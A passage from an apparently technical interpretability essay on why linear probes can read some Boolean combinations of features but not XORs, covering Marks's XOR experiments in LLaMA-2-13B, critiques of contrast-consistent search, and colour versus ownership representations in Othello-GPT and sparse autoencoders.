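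The audit could not check automated interpretation or the suite's causal-editing test against known features, because both need a real language model or real text. It measured how much all six scores vary when the same evaluation of the same SAE is repeated with a new random seed. For sparse probing with one latent on the suite's original five datasets, two single-seed scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. A variant with the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues lowers that threshold to 0.004. A gap of 0.02 between colour and ownership would be too small to be reliable after one run of the five-dataset version, but could be a real difference on the larger one.

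## Boolean combinations and the limits of a linear probe

A linear probe can recover one feature almost perfectly and fail completely on another that is interdefinable with it, a gap much too large to be noise. The simplest example is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two features is true. Disc ownership in Othello is a familiar case.

### Four corners

Let two features $a$ and $b$ take the value $+1$ when true and $-1$ when false, and let a network encode them as

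$$h = a\,u + b\,v,$$

where the directions $u$ and $v$ are not parallel. The score of a linear probe, $w \cdot h + c$, then equals $\alpha a + \beta b + c$, with $\alpha = w \cdot u$ and $\beta = w \cdot v$. Training can give $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $c$ any values, and a positive score means "yes".

| Feature | Score | Both true | Only $a$ | Only $b$ | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $a$ | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
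| $b$ | $b$ | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| $a$ and $b$ | $a+b-1$ | +1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| $a$ or $b$ | $a+b+1$ | +3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Reversing the signs gives the negations, as before.

For the XOR, the score must be positive in the two middle columns of numbers and negative in the two outer ones. The middle scores are $\alpha - \beta + c$ and $-\alpha + \beta + c$, which add up to $2c$, so $c$ must be positive. The outer scores are $\alpha + \beta + c$ and $-\alpha - \beta + c$, which also add up to $2c$, so $c$ must be negative. No probe can satisfy both conditions, whatever the lengths of $u$ and $v$ or the angle between them.

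Two features have sixteen Boolean functions, counting "always true" and "always false", and a linear probe can read all of them here except XOR and its negation. Moving the four points within the plane could make XOR readable, but it would make some other function unreadable, because by Radon's theorem any four points in a plane can be split into two groups that no line separates.

A probe that fails to learn an XOR can still reach 75% accuracy if the four combinations of $a$ and $b$ are equally common, because "$a$ or $b$" matches the XOR on three of them. The baseline for such experiments is therefore 75%, not 50%.

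If $x$ is the XOR of $a$ and $b$, and all three take values of $\pm 1$, then $x = -ab$ and $b = -ax$, so the pairs $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, x\}$ can each be defined from the other. But a linear probe cannot recover $x$ from a network with directions only for $a$ and $b$, or $b$ from a network with directions only for $a$ and $x$.

### What a third direction adds

Now let the network encode the product as well:

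$$h = a\,u + b\,v + \gamma\,ab\,t,$$

where $t$ is a direction outside the plane of $u$ and $v$, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the product's encoding. The four points become the corners of a tetrahedron. Any function of $a$ and $b$ has the form $c_0 + c_1 a + c_2 b + c_3 ab$, because four coefficients are enough to fit four cases. A linear probe can therefore read all sixteen functions, and with them every interdefinable set. If $u$, $v$ and $t$ are orthogonal unit vectors, the probe needs a weight of $c_3/\gamma$ along $t$. When $\gamma$ is small, the weight is large and amplifies any noise in that direction, so the sets can still differ in how easy they are to read.

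A layer cannot make every XOR of a large number of features linearly readable. Ten features have 1,023 XORs, one for each non-empty subset, and each further feature roughly doubles the number. Forster's theorem, a result from complexity theory, implies that a layer needs at least $2^{n/2}$ dimensions to make all the XORs of $n$ independent features linearly readable, so a layer with 5,120 dimensions can do this for at most 24 features. A language model could still make the XORs of many pairs readable, since 25 features have only 300 pairs.

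### Do language models encode arbitrary XORs?

In 2024 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks tested whether language models have such a third direction even for features that there is no evident reason to combine. He expected to find none. He used LLaMA-2-13B and a dataset of 1,500 plain claims about the location of cities and the negation of each. He put "Alice:" in front of half the claims and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each sentence thus had three features: whether it began with Alice, whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. Marks took the activation at the final full stop in layer 14, trained linear probes on 80% of the sentences and tested them on the rest.

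The probes classified the XORs with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. The result for "not XOR true" is not very surprising, because this XOR is the truth of the underlying claim before negation, which a model might well compute. A model has no similar use for "Alice XOR not", so that XOR is the better test.

Marks then centred the negated and plain sentences separately, subtracting each group's average activation from every activation in that group. Linear probes could no longer detect "not", but they could still detect "Alice XOR not". In the formula above, $b$ is constant among the negated sentences, so their average contains $b\,v$ and the subtraction removes it. The term $\gamma\,ab\,t$ averages to zero because half of the sentences are Alice's, so the subtraction leaves it in place.

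He got similar accuracies when he moved the names to the end of the sentence, and when he used random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". As a control, he shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps much of the weights' statistics. "Alice" and "not" remained readable, as expected, because a word has the same embedding wherever it occurs. Accuracy on "Alice XOR not" did not exceed 75%. So a large network with arbitrary weights is not enough to produce the effect.

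The main dataset had only 2,400 training sentences, fewer than the activation's 5,120 dimensions, so a linear probe could fit practically any labels on them and only the test accuracy is informative. Some probes on the shuffled model scored below 50%. Marks attributed this to the small, balanced dataset, in which a word that happens to occur mostly in true training sentences will occur mostly in false test sentences. He reran the probes on 10,000 inputs as a check.

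Others had less success. One person who ran the Alice and Bob test on a different model, with 100,000 Amazon reviews, reported preliminary results of over 90% accuracy for the separate features but at most 75% for the XOR. Another group tried Pythia-70M, a far smaller model, and exceeded 75% only in the last layer at one stage of training. Since a probe that computed only "or" would score 75%, these are mostly failures to find the XOR. The effect seems real in LLaMA-2-13B, but it would be a considerable overstatement to say that linear probes can find arbitrary XORs in any language model.

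### Why the XOR might be there

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, whose remarks had prompted the experiments, suggested that XORs are useful. If a model has a third direction for $a$ XOR $b$, later layers can read any function of $a$ and $b$ linearly. An early layer might also compute many combinations, even if later layers use only a few. Marks asked why such a model would compute XORs only for pairs of features. Shah answered that XORs of many features help prediction less, so training would devote less capacity to them. Marks was not satisfied, because "Alice XOR not" does not seem to help prediction either.

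A commenter on Marks's results proposed interference instead. Suppose that the network writes $a$ in a slightly different direction depending on $b$, with $u + \delta$ when $b$ is true and $u - \delta$ when it is false. Then

$$h = a(u + b\,\delta) + b\,v = a\,u + b\,v + ab\,\delta,$$

and a product direction appears although no part of the network computes the product for its own sake. This could happen if the same attention heads (the components that move information between words) handle both features and have less capacity for one when the other is present. In a small experiment with random vectors and ten untrained layers, another commenter could read XORs only if the input contained many copies of each feature. Redundancy of this kind is common in language models, though perhaps not to the degree the experiment needed.

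Marks leaned towards a third explanation, noisy aggregation. If $a$ and $b$ are coded as 0 or 1, "$a$ XOR $b$" equals $a + b - 2\,(a \text{ and } b)$, so a network that stores the conjunction along with $a$ and $b$ makes the XOR readable too. It is easy to see why a model would have a direction for "first name Michael and surname Jordan", but much harder to see why it would have one for "Alice and not". However, many useful features might each correlate slightly with "Alice and not", and a probe could add them up. Marks was still uncomfortable with this explanation, because nearly perfect accuracy would require either very many such features or a few very precise ones.

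The geometry suggests that the XOR is a minor part of the activation. In Marks's plots, "not" lay along the direction of greatest variation and "Alice" along the third greatest, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth direction onwards. This fits both by-product explanations, as well as the view that XORs are useful but less so than the original features.

### Boolean functions from shared neurons

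Newgas (2025) followed up the question in *Compressed Computation*, using a toy model small enough to explain in full. The model has 100 inputs, three of which are on at a time, and has to compute the "and" of all 4,950 pairs with 1,000 neurons and a linear readout. Hänni and colleagues posed this problem in 2024 and gave a theoretical solution in which each neuron reads only a few inputs. In the trained model, each neuron instead read every input, with a weight that took one of two values, typically 0.1 or −0.25, in no discernible pattern.

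For any two inputs $v_1$ and $v_2$, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. The table gives their outputs with an offset of 0.05, ignoring all other inputs.

| $v_1$ | $v_2$ | A: weights 0.1, 0.1 | B1: 0.1, −0.25 | B2: −0.25, 0.1 | C: −0.25, −0.25 | $4(A + C - B1 - B2)$ | $\tfrac{20}{3}(B1 + B2 - 2C)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
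| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second column from the right shows AND, which the network learned to compute. The last column shows XOR, which the network was not trained to compute, but a linear probe can read it from the same neurons. A linear probe can also read any other function of the two inputs from these neurons.

In practice, the other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over many neurons. Newgas estimates that the error variance grows with the square of the number of active inputs and is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. With about ten or more active inputs, training tended to produce cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs and multiplying the sum by 0.4.

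This circuit also suggests why probes usually find the simpler feature. Reading a single input requires weights of size 4, 4, 2.67 and 2.67 on the four classes, while reading the XOR requires a weight of zero on class A and weights of size 6.67, 6.67 and 13.33 on the others. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights will therefore normally favour the single input, although Newgas notes that a different penalty may reverse the preference in some settings.

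A random, frozen first layer gave a similar pattern of readouts, which seems to conflict with the result from Marks's shuffled model. But the toy model's task is easier because its inputs are sparse and every neuron receives them directly, whereas in the shuffled LLaMA the two features pass through many layers of scrambled computation. The toy model shows how XORs could become readable as a by-product of computing other Boolean functions, but it does not show whether this happens in LLaMA-2-13B.

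### A probe trained where one feature never varies

If XORs are readable, they can degrade a probe for an ordinary feature. Suppose someone trains a probe for $a$ on data in which $b$ is always false. Then $ab = -a$, and the activation is $a(u - \gamma t) - v$. If $u$, $v$ and $t$ are orthogonal unit vectors, a probe with penalised weights learns the direction $u - \gamma t$, and its scores on the training data are $a(1 + \gamma^2)$. On new data with $b$ always true, the activation is $a(u + \gamma t) + v$ and the score is $a(1 - \gamma^2)$.

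If the product is as strong as the original features ($\gamma = 1$), every score is zero and the probe is useless. Marks worried about this case. Because $b$ is constant in the training data, it correlates with nothing there, and a check for confounding features would miss it. But if $\gamma = 0.5$, the scores only shrink from $\pm 1.25$ to $\pm 0.75$, and without noise every answer is still right. Shah made a similar point, that a weaker XOR direction need not reduce accuracy.

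In Marks's transfer tests, a truth probe trained on Alice's sentences worked well on Bob's, but transfer from plain sentences to negated ones was worse. These results fit a weak product of truth and "Alice" and a stronger product of truth and "not". That is roughly what one would expect if combining truth with "not" is useful to the model and combining it with "Alice" is of little use.

### Searching for truth without labels

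Marks and Shah had started out arguing about contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS looks for a direction that separates true statements from false ones without using any labels. It turns each yes-or-no question $q$ into two texts, $x^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "No". It normalises the activations of the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, in order to remove the obvious difference in the final word. Then it trains a linear probe $p$ to minimise, over all the questions, the sum of

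$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

The left-hand term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The other term stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. The hope was that few features besides truth behave so consistently.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) argues that a probe for any yes-or-no feature of the question can reach zero loss. Suppose $g$ is the feature "the question has more than ten words", and a probe outputs $g(q)$ on $x^+$ and $1 - g(q)$ on $x^-$. The two outputs add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero. This probe for long questions therefore scores as well as a perfect probe for truth.

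Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. Any probe can be made to answer according to $g$ without changing its loss, by replacing $p$ with $1 - p$ for both texts on every question where its answer differs from $g$. (The proof uses a symmetrical version of the loss, because the original is slightly biased towards low probabilities.) The loss alone is therefore never a reason to think that a probe has found truth.

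As Farquhar and colleagues say, neither theorem guarantees that a linear probe can express the arbitrary feature. Let $e$ be $+1$ for texts ending in "Yes" and $-1$ for those ending in "No", and let $d = \pm 1$ be some feature of the question. To output $d$ consistently, a probe must output "yes" when $d$ and $e$ agree, so it has to detect the product $de$, which is the XOR of the two features up to sign. The direction for $d$ alone would not work, since $d$ is the same in both texts, and normalisation has removed the direction for $e$. Truth has the same form, because the text is true when "the correct answer is yes" and "the text ends in yes" agree. CCS therefore always needs a product direction, but its loss does not specify which. Marks had doubted that a model would have such a direction for a feature with no bearing on the question.

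Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues suggest that unsupervised methods can recover an irrelevant feature instead of the intended one. The researchers gave the language model Chinchilla-70B film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Without the extra words, CCS and two standard methods, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, recovered the sentiment well. Adding the words reduced all three methods' accuracy on sentiment to 50%. The two standard methods mostly found the random word instead, and many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in their starting values, identified it with 100% accuracy. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all the paper's experiments, so the activations still contained the sentiment.

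In a more realistic version, the prompt mentions that Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, thinks the review is positive or negative. Her opinion is random, but the unsupervised methods predicted it instead of the review's sentiment. The direction they found may track Alice's opinion, or only whether the word for her opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt. The two always coincide in the data, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.

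Accuracy also changed without such conspicuous distractors, which real datasets may rarely contain. When the researchers only varied the wording of the prompt, in ways a practitioner might, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, changed noticeably for Chinchilla. CCS also agreed with principal component analysis, which ignores consistency, more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that normalisation removes the most salient difference between the two texts, but the next most salient one is not necessarily knowledge.

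One defense of CCS is that a model has only a few truth-like features, so one could list them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from features for what many different groups believe. In a separate post, they gave a 70% probability that unsupervised methods based on consistency will not be directly helpful. Marks thought that a list of different groups' beliefs might be manageable, but not if it also included arbitrary Boolean combinations. How strong those combinations are is therefore a key question for CCS as well as for ordinary probes.

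### Red triangles

A linear probe can also detect a combination that the network does not represent separately. Let $R$ be 1 for red shapes and $T$ be 1 for triangles, with 0 otherwise, and let the activation be $h = R\,r + T\,t$, where $r$ and $t$ are now orthogonal unit vectors for the two features. A probe with the score $R + T - 1.5$ identifies red triangles perfectly, although the network has no direction for them beyond the ones for "red" and "triangle". *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation* (2026) distinguishes more generally between features that are represented linearly and features that are also accessible to a linear readout, and shows that the number of features a model can store depends on which is required.

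Varying the strength of a feature can expose the mistake. If a vivid red circle has $R = 2$, the probe's score is $+0.5$ and it classifies the circle as a red triangle. The probe's success at computing "and" in the table of scores therefore depends on each feature being either on or off. If both features vary continuously and count as true above a threshold, a straight line may not separate the cases where both are true from the rest.

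A more direct test uses the average activations for the four kinds of shape:

$$k = \bar h_{\text{red triangle}} - \bar h_{\text{other red}} - \bar h_{\text{other triangle}} + \bar h_{\text{neither}} .$$

If the network only adds a vector for "red" and a vector for "triangle", $k$ is zero. If it also adds a vector for red triangles, $k$ is that vector. A linear probe that predicts "red XOR triangle" with much more than 75% accuracy on balanced data is also evidence that the network represents something beyond the sum of the first two vectors, because a linear probe can reach only about 75% from that sum alone.

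A non-zero $k$ still does not settle the name of the combination. Writing $RT$ for "red and triangle", $R \lor T$ for "red or triangle" and $R \oplus T$ for the XOR, one gets

$$R\,r + T\,t + RT\,k = R(r + k) + T(t + k) - (R \lor T)\,k = R\big(r + \tfrac{k}{2}\big) + T\big(t + \tfrac{k}{2}\big) - (R \oplus T)\,\tfrac{k}{2}.$$

All three expressions describe identical activations, so probe accuracy cannot distinguish them. The first has a direction for red triangles, the second for shapes that are red or triangular or both, and the third for shapes that are red or triangular but not both.

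Whether the model uses what the probe reads is a separate question. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into SAE latents. It ranked the latents by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Switching off latents that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for latents that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones. The corresponding experiment for red triangles would remove $k$ from the activations, leave $r$ and $t$ in place, and check whether the model's answers about red triangles change more than its answers about red circles.

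## Disc colour and disc ownership in models trained on Othello

The XOR problem arose unintentionally in networks trained on Othello. Linear probes recover almost perfectly whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, but they recover its colour little better than chance, even though either fact, together with whose turn it is, determines the other. Researchers first probed for colour and took the poor results as evidence that the network did not represent the board linearly.

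### A network that sees only moves

Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so a move can alter squares some distance away.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. It has eight layers and 512-dimensional activations. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, which hold discs from the start. The network receives a game only as a sequence of these tokens, with no information about the board, the rules or the colour of any disc.

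The version that most later work uses was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the team trained another version without any games that opened with C4, one of the four possible first moves. That version predicted illegal moves 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

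Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of the squares in every layer, modestly better than the 27% to 29% in a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7%. On the random network they misclassified at least 25%, so training must have made the board much easier to read. Without this comparison, the low error might have been explained by the probes working out the board themselves from traces of the moves. The team concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

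### The same discs with other labels

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Neel Nanda describes how he reached a different conclusion. He had noticed neurons that fired on every other move. One of them, in layer 5, seemed to fire on Black's turns if D1 was white and E2 was black, and on White's turns if D1 was black and E2 was white. In both cases, the opponent owns D1 and the player to move owns E2.

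Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea on Li's network by changing the three labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty". Linear probes then worked almost perfectly. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own network of the same design and probed every layer with both sets of labels, so theirs is the cleanest comparison. The table gives the percentage of squares the probes misclassified in each layer.

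| Layer | Li and colleagues: linear, colour | Li and colleagues: nonlinear, colour | Hazineh and colleagues: linear, colour | Hazineh and colleagues: linear, ownership | Nanda and colleagues: linear, ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 24.3 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 24.3 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 24.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 24.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
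| 6 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 24.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 25.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 25.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Nanda and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 7, but their first value, an error of 9.1%, must have been measured after the first layer. They report that before that layer a probe distinguishes empty squares from occupied ones with only 76.8% accuracy. No probe can get all three classes right more often than it gets emptiness right, so the error there could not be as low as 9.1%.

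Most of the linear colour probes' success comes from empty squares, which have the same label whether discs are labelled by colour or by ownership. A square is empty if no one has played there, and a linear probe can detect this with 98.9% accuracy after the first attention step. In Li's data, discs cover about 53% of the squares on average. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed disc colours at random would be wrong on about 26% of all squares, compared with 20% to 25% for the linear colour probes. If those probes made no mistakes about emptiness, they classified the colour of only 53% to 61% of the discs correctly. Under the same assumption, the best ownership probes were right for about 99% of the discs.

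The linear probe for colour failed for the same reason that linear probes fail on any XOR. If "black", "mine" and "Black to move" each count as $+1$ and their opposites as $-1$, a disc's colour is the product of its ownership and the turn. A linear probe cannot recover this product from a network that has directions only for ownership and turn. If the network had directions only for colour and turn instead, the ownership probe would have failed.

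Nanda suspects that Li's nonlinear probe read ownership and turn separately and computed their XOR. The turn should be easy to read, because it depends only on the number of moves so far, apart from occasional passes. The table shows that in every layer, the nonlinear probe for colour made more mistakes than the linear probe for ownership on the same network. This fits Nanda's explanation, in which the colour probe has to perform an extra step.

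Researchers had expected different results. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing something from linear features, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both Li's paper and the later one, had thought the representation was nonlinear.

### One player's turns at a time

A linear probe for colour does work if it is trained only on examples from one player's turns, as expected from the earlier example of coextensive features.

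Nanda trained probes on activations from layer 6 over four million games, leaving out the first and last five moves of each. He trained one probe only on Black's turns and another only on White's. Both classified disc colour almost perfectly, and their directions were almost exactly opposite. A probe trained on one player's turns also worked fairly well on the other's when he reversed its predictions, though less well in the corners.

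A probe trained on all moves fails because the directions are opposite. If $u$ is the network's direction for "mine", then $u$ points towards black on Black's turns and towards white on White's. Half of the examples pull the probe's weights towards $u$ and the other half towards $-u$, so they cancel out.

A researcher who trained and tested a linear probe only on Black's turns might well have reported that the network represents disc colour linearly, but on White's turns that probe would have named the wrong colour for nearly every disc.

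### Why a network might encode ownership

Colour seems the more natural description to a person watching a game, because a move changes the colour of only the trapped discs. The ownership of the trapped discs stays the same, because they belong to the opponent before the move and to the new player's opponent after the turn passes. Every other disc switches from "mine" to "yours" or back.

Colour would therefore be more convenient for a program that stores a board and updates it after every move. But a transformer like Othello-GPT has no stored board. Nanda points out that it must compute the position after every move in parallel, within a fixed number of layers, so it gains less from a description that stays constant between moves.

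Ownership is more convenient than colour for finding legal moves. The rule is the same for both players, and Hazineh and colleagues note that it depends only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. The layer-5 neuron that Nanda had noticed seemed to fire when C0 was empty, D1 was "theirs" and E2 was "mine" (he numbers the squares from 0). These squares are adjacent on a diagonal, so this is the pattern in which a disc played on C0 would trap the one on D1. The network predicts moves for Black and White alternately, and with ownership one neuron can detect this pattern for both, whereas with colour the network would need to detect a separate pattern for each player and combine it with whose turn it is.

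The attention heads also distinguish the players by whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attended only to moves by the player about to move, and others that attended only to the opponent's moves. Hazineh and colleagues counted more than 99% of the heads in layers 3 and 4 as one of these two types, but only about 22% in layer 7. The heads alone cannot determine who owns a disc, because it may have been flipped since it was placed. But they show that the network separates the current player's moves from the opponent's from early on.

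In hindsight, all this makes ownership a reasonable feature for the models to represent, though no one has shown that training had to produce it. Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They also imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects, with one neuron that stores the square of the distance between them. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Squared distance may be the more natural quantity for the network because it appears in Newton's law.

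### Changing the board inside the network

A probe can read information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the network's internal representation of the board and checked whether its predictions changed to match. They altered the activation at the latest move until the nonlinear probe output a different state for one chosen square, and repeated the edit in each later layer. Then they compared the moves the network predicted to be legal with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both wrong additions and omissions.

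Edits from layer 5 onwards reduced the average from 2.23 errors per case to 0.22. On boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 1.76 to 0.18, so the network was not just recalling familiar positions. Edits based on the linear colour probe gave worse results than no edit.

Nanda and colleagues used only vector addition to turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, adding a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activation in every layer. Over 1,000 cases, this lowered the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 they list for the nonlinear method. They also found a direction for whether the latest move had flipped a disc. Subtracting it for a disc that had just flipped reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

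These edits show that the network uses the direction, but a single edit cannot show whether it represents ownership or colour, because changing a disc from "yours" to "mine" in a given position also changes its colour. Comparing edits on Black's and White's turns can distinguish the two. A "black" direction should turn discs black on either player's turn, while a "mine" direction should turn them black on Black's turns and white on White's. The evidence favours ownership, because one "mine" direction worked across many positions and Li's linear colour edits failed.

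Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and found that the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect, although ownership was as easy to read there as anywhere. They also trained a one-layer network, in which ownership was about as readable as in the first layer of the full network, but editing it did not change the predicted moves in the expected way. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer did use the information. High probe accuracy in a layer is thus poor evidence that later computations depend on the information.

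Even the full network does not seem to rely on the board alone. From about the thirtieth move onwards, Nanda and colleagues often found all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probes read the whole board correctly. Edits still worked in this part of the game, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The team suggests that on crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves, the network uses simpler shortcuts alongside its representation of the board.

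### What sparse autoencoders find

Results for SAEs are harder to interpret than those for probes, partly because they depend even more on which labels the researchers used. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on layer 6 of Li's network. They report that many latents in their chess and Othello SAEs track superficial properties, such as the presence of a particular token, but that others seem to track pieces on particular squares or squares where a move is legal.

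The paper defines the Othello labels by colour, but one of its figure captions describes a latent for a chess knight "owned by the player to move". Because the caption concerns chess, it does not contradict the Othello definition, but it suggests that the team was also thinking in terms of ownership. Anyone using the Othello scores should check the published code to see which labels the team used.

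The choice between scoring by colour and scoring by ownership could greatly affect the results. In layer 6, linear probes recover ownership almost perfectly and colour hardly at all, so one might expect SAE latents to follow ownership too. As the made-up dictionaries showed earlier, perfect latents for "mine" and "yours" would get a coverage of only 0.50 and a board reconstruction of zero when scored by colour, but perfect scores on both measures when scored by ownership.

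Latents that fire only on one player's turns would be less affected. A latent for "black disc with Black to move" is always right when it fires, whether the label is "black" or "mine". If the same SAE scored much higher with ownership labels than with colour labels, that would mean its latents track ownership on both players' turns, while a small gap could mean that they are specific to one player's turns.

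Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, did label squares by ownership, as empty, own or enemy. They trained their own Othello network and compared SAEs with linear probes in all eight layers. For the SAEs, they selected the 50 latents that best classified the state of a square, provided the AUROC was above 0.7, and counted how often each square appeared among them over ten training runs. Corners and edges were prominent in layer 1, while central squares, whose discs flip often, were more prominent in layers 2 and 4. For the probes, they counted the neurons whose weights were similar to the probe's direction for each square, and saw no such clear pattern.

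Du and colleagues conclude that SAEs reveal more distinct features than linear probes do. But one of their maps counts latents and the other counts neurons, so the difference between the maps does not measure a difference in recovery. An AUROC of 0.7 is also a lenient threshold. Their probes' accuracy rose from layer to layer, as in the earlier studies, and the maps do not show that any latent matched it. The team did not repeat the comparison with colour labels.

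Du and colleagues' results for "stable" discs, which no later move can flip, contain a small example of logical equivalence. The study counts any disc in a corner as stable, so "this corner is stable" and "this corner is occupied" are true in exactly the same positions. The two highest scores in layer 2 of one run, both about 0.95, were for corner squares. These scores are equally good evidence that the latents detect occupied corners. They caution that the latents may track simpler properties related to corners and edges.

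Robert Aizi gives a more discouraging figure in the title of a 2024 report, which Du and colleagues cite: SAEs found only 9 of 180 board-state features in OthelloGPT. Any such count depends on how close a match has to be, and probes have the advantage of being trained on labels. Still, the result is far short of the over 99% accuracy that linear probes achieve for ownership.

### Other models and renamed games

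Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. After training on all the random games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. To compare two models, they looked for a linear map from one model's activations to the other's on the same games, then measured how similar the aligned activations were. They chose this method over probes, which they consider prone to spurious correlations. On the random games, the cosine similarity ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 when they gave the method matching pairs of activations, and from 0.73 to 0.97 when they did not.

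However, the models in this comparison were trained on only 20,000 games. As a result, between 27% and 38% of their top predictions on random games were illegal, so they are very unlikely to have represented the board accurately. Some of the similarity may come from simpler information, such as which squares are occupied. Because the method needs no disc labels, it avoids the choice between colour and ownership, but it also cannot show which of them the models encode.

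Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, studied a different kind of equivalence, between two games. They trained one network on both ordinary Othello and Iago, a version with the same rules but a scrambled vocabulary, so that each token stands for a different square. Anyone with the key could translate any game of one into a game of the other. The team then trained separate linear probes for the two games, both times with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty".

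The average cosine similarity between the probes' corresponding directions, such as those for "the disc on C3 is mine", was about 0.03, no better than chance. After the team rotated one set of directions to fit the other as closely as possible, the similarity was 0.98. The right baseline here is 0.68, because a rotation in 512 dimensions is flexible enough to bring even shuffled probe weights to that level. In general, high similarity after alignment is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem.

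In a stricter test, Chawla and colleagues fitted a single rotation directly to pairs of activations from matching games, pooled over all layers. They then gave the network new games of ordinary Othello, rotated the activations in one layer, and checked whether the network predicted the corresponding moves in Iago. Without the rotation, the network scored $-2.9$ on a scale where 1 is an ideal prediction and 0 is a uniform guess. With the rotation, its predictions were nearly perfect in every layer except layer 8.

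Another pair of games had different rules. In the variant, a move flips only the outermost two of the trapped discs, so the same moves can lead to different boards. The two games are therefore not equivalent, yet their directions had a similarity of about 0.95 without any rotation. Because the directions for two equivalent games looked unrelated, similar directions are neither necessary nor sufficient for two games to be equivalent.

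The match between Othello and Iago is a match between two games under one description. It does not imply that colour and ownership, two descriptions of one game, are equally easy to recover. A rotation $\Omega$ preserves everything a linear probe can read, because

$$(\Omega w)\cdot(\Omega h) = w \cdot h .$$

If a probe with weights $w$ finds "mine" in one game, the probe with weights $\Omega w$ finds it equally well in the other.

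No rotation of the activations can turn ownership into colour. Suppose a linear map $A$ turned every activation $h$ into one from which a linear probe with weights $w$ could read colour. Since $w\cdot(Ah) = (A^{\top}w)\cdot h$, a probe with weights $A^{\top}w$ could already read colour from the original activation, and the experiments found no probe that does. Translating ownership into colour requires keeping the "mine" and "yours" directions as they are on Black's turns and swapping them on White's. Each operation is linear, but a single linear map can't switch between them because it applies the same operation on every turn.

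## How sparsity favours one of several equivalent descriptions

In the Othello network, a linear probe can recover ownership but not colour. Other interchangeable descriptions are equally easy for a linear probe to recover, because each is a sum or difference of the others, but an SAE may have latents for only one of them. This is because SAE training penalises active latents, so each description incurs a sparsity penalty, which can be calculated by hand in simple cases.

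### The rarer side of a negation

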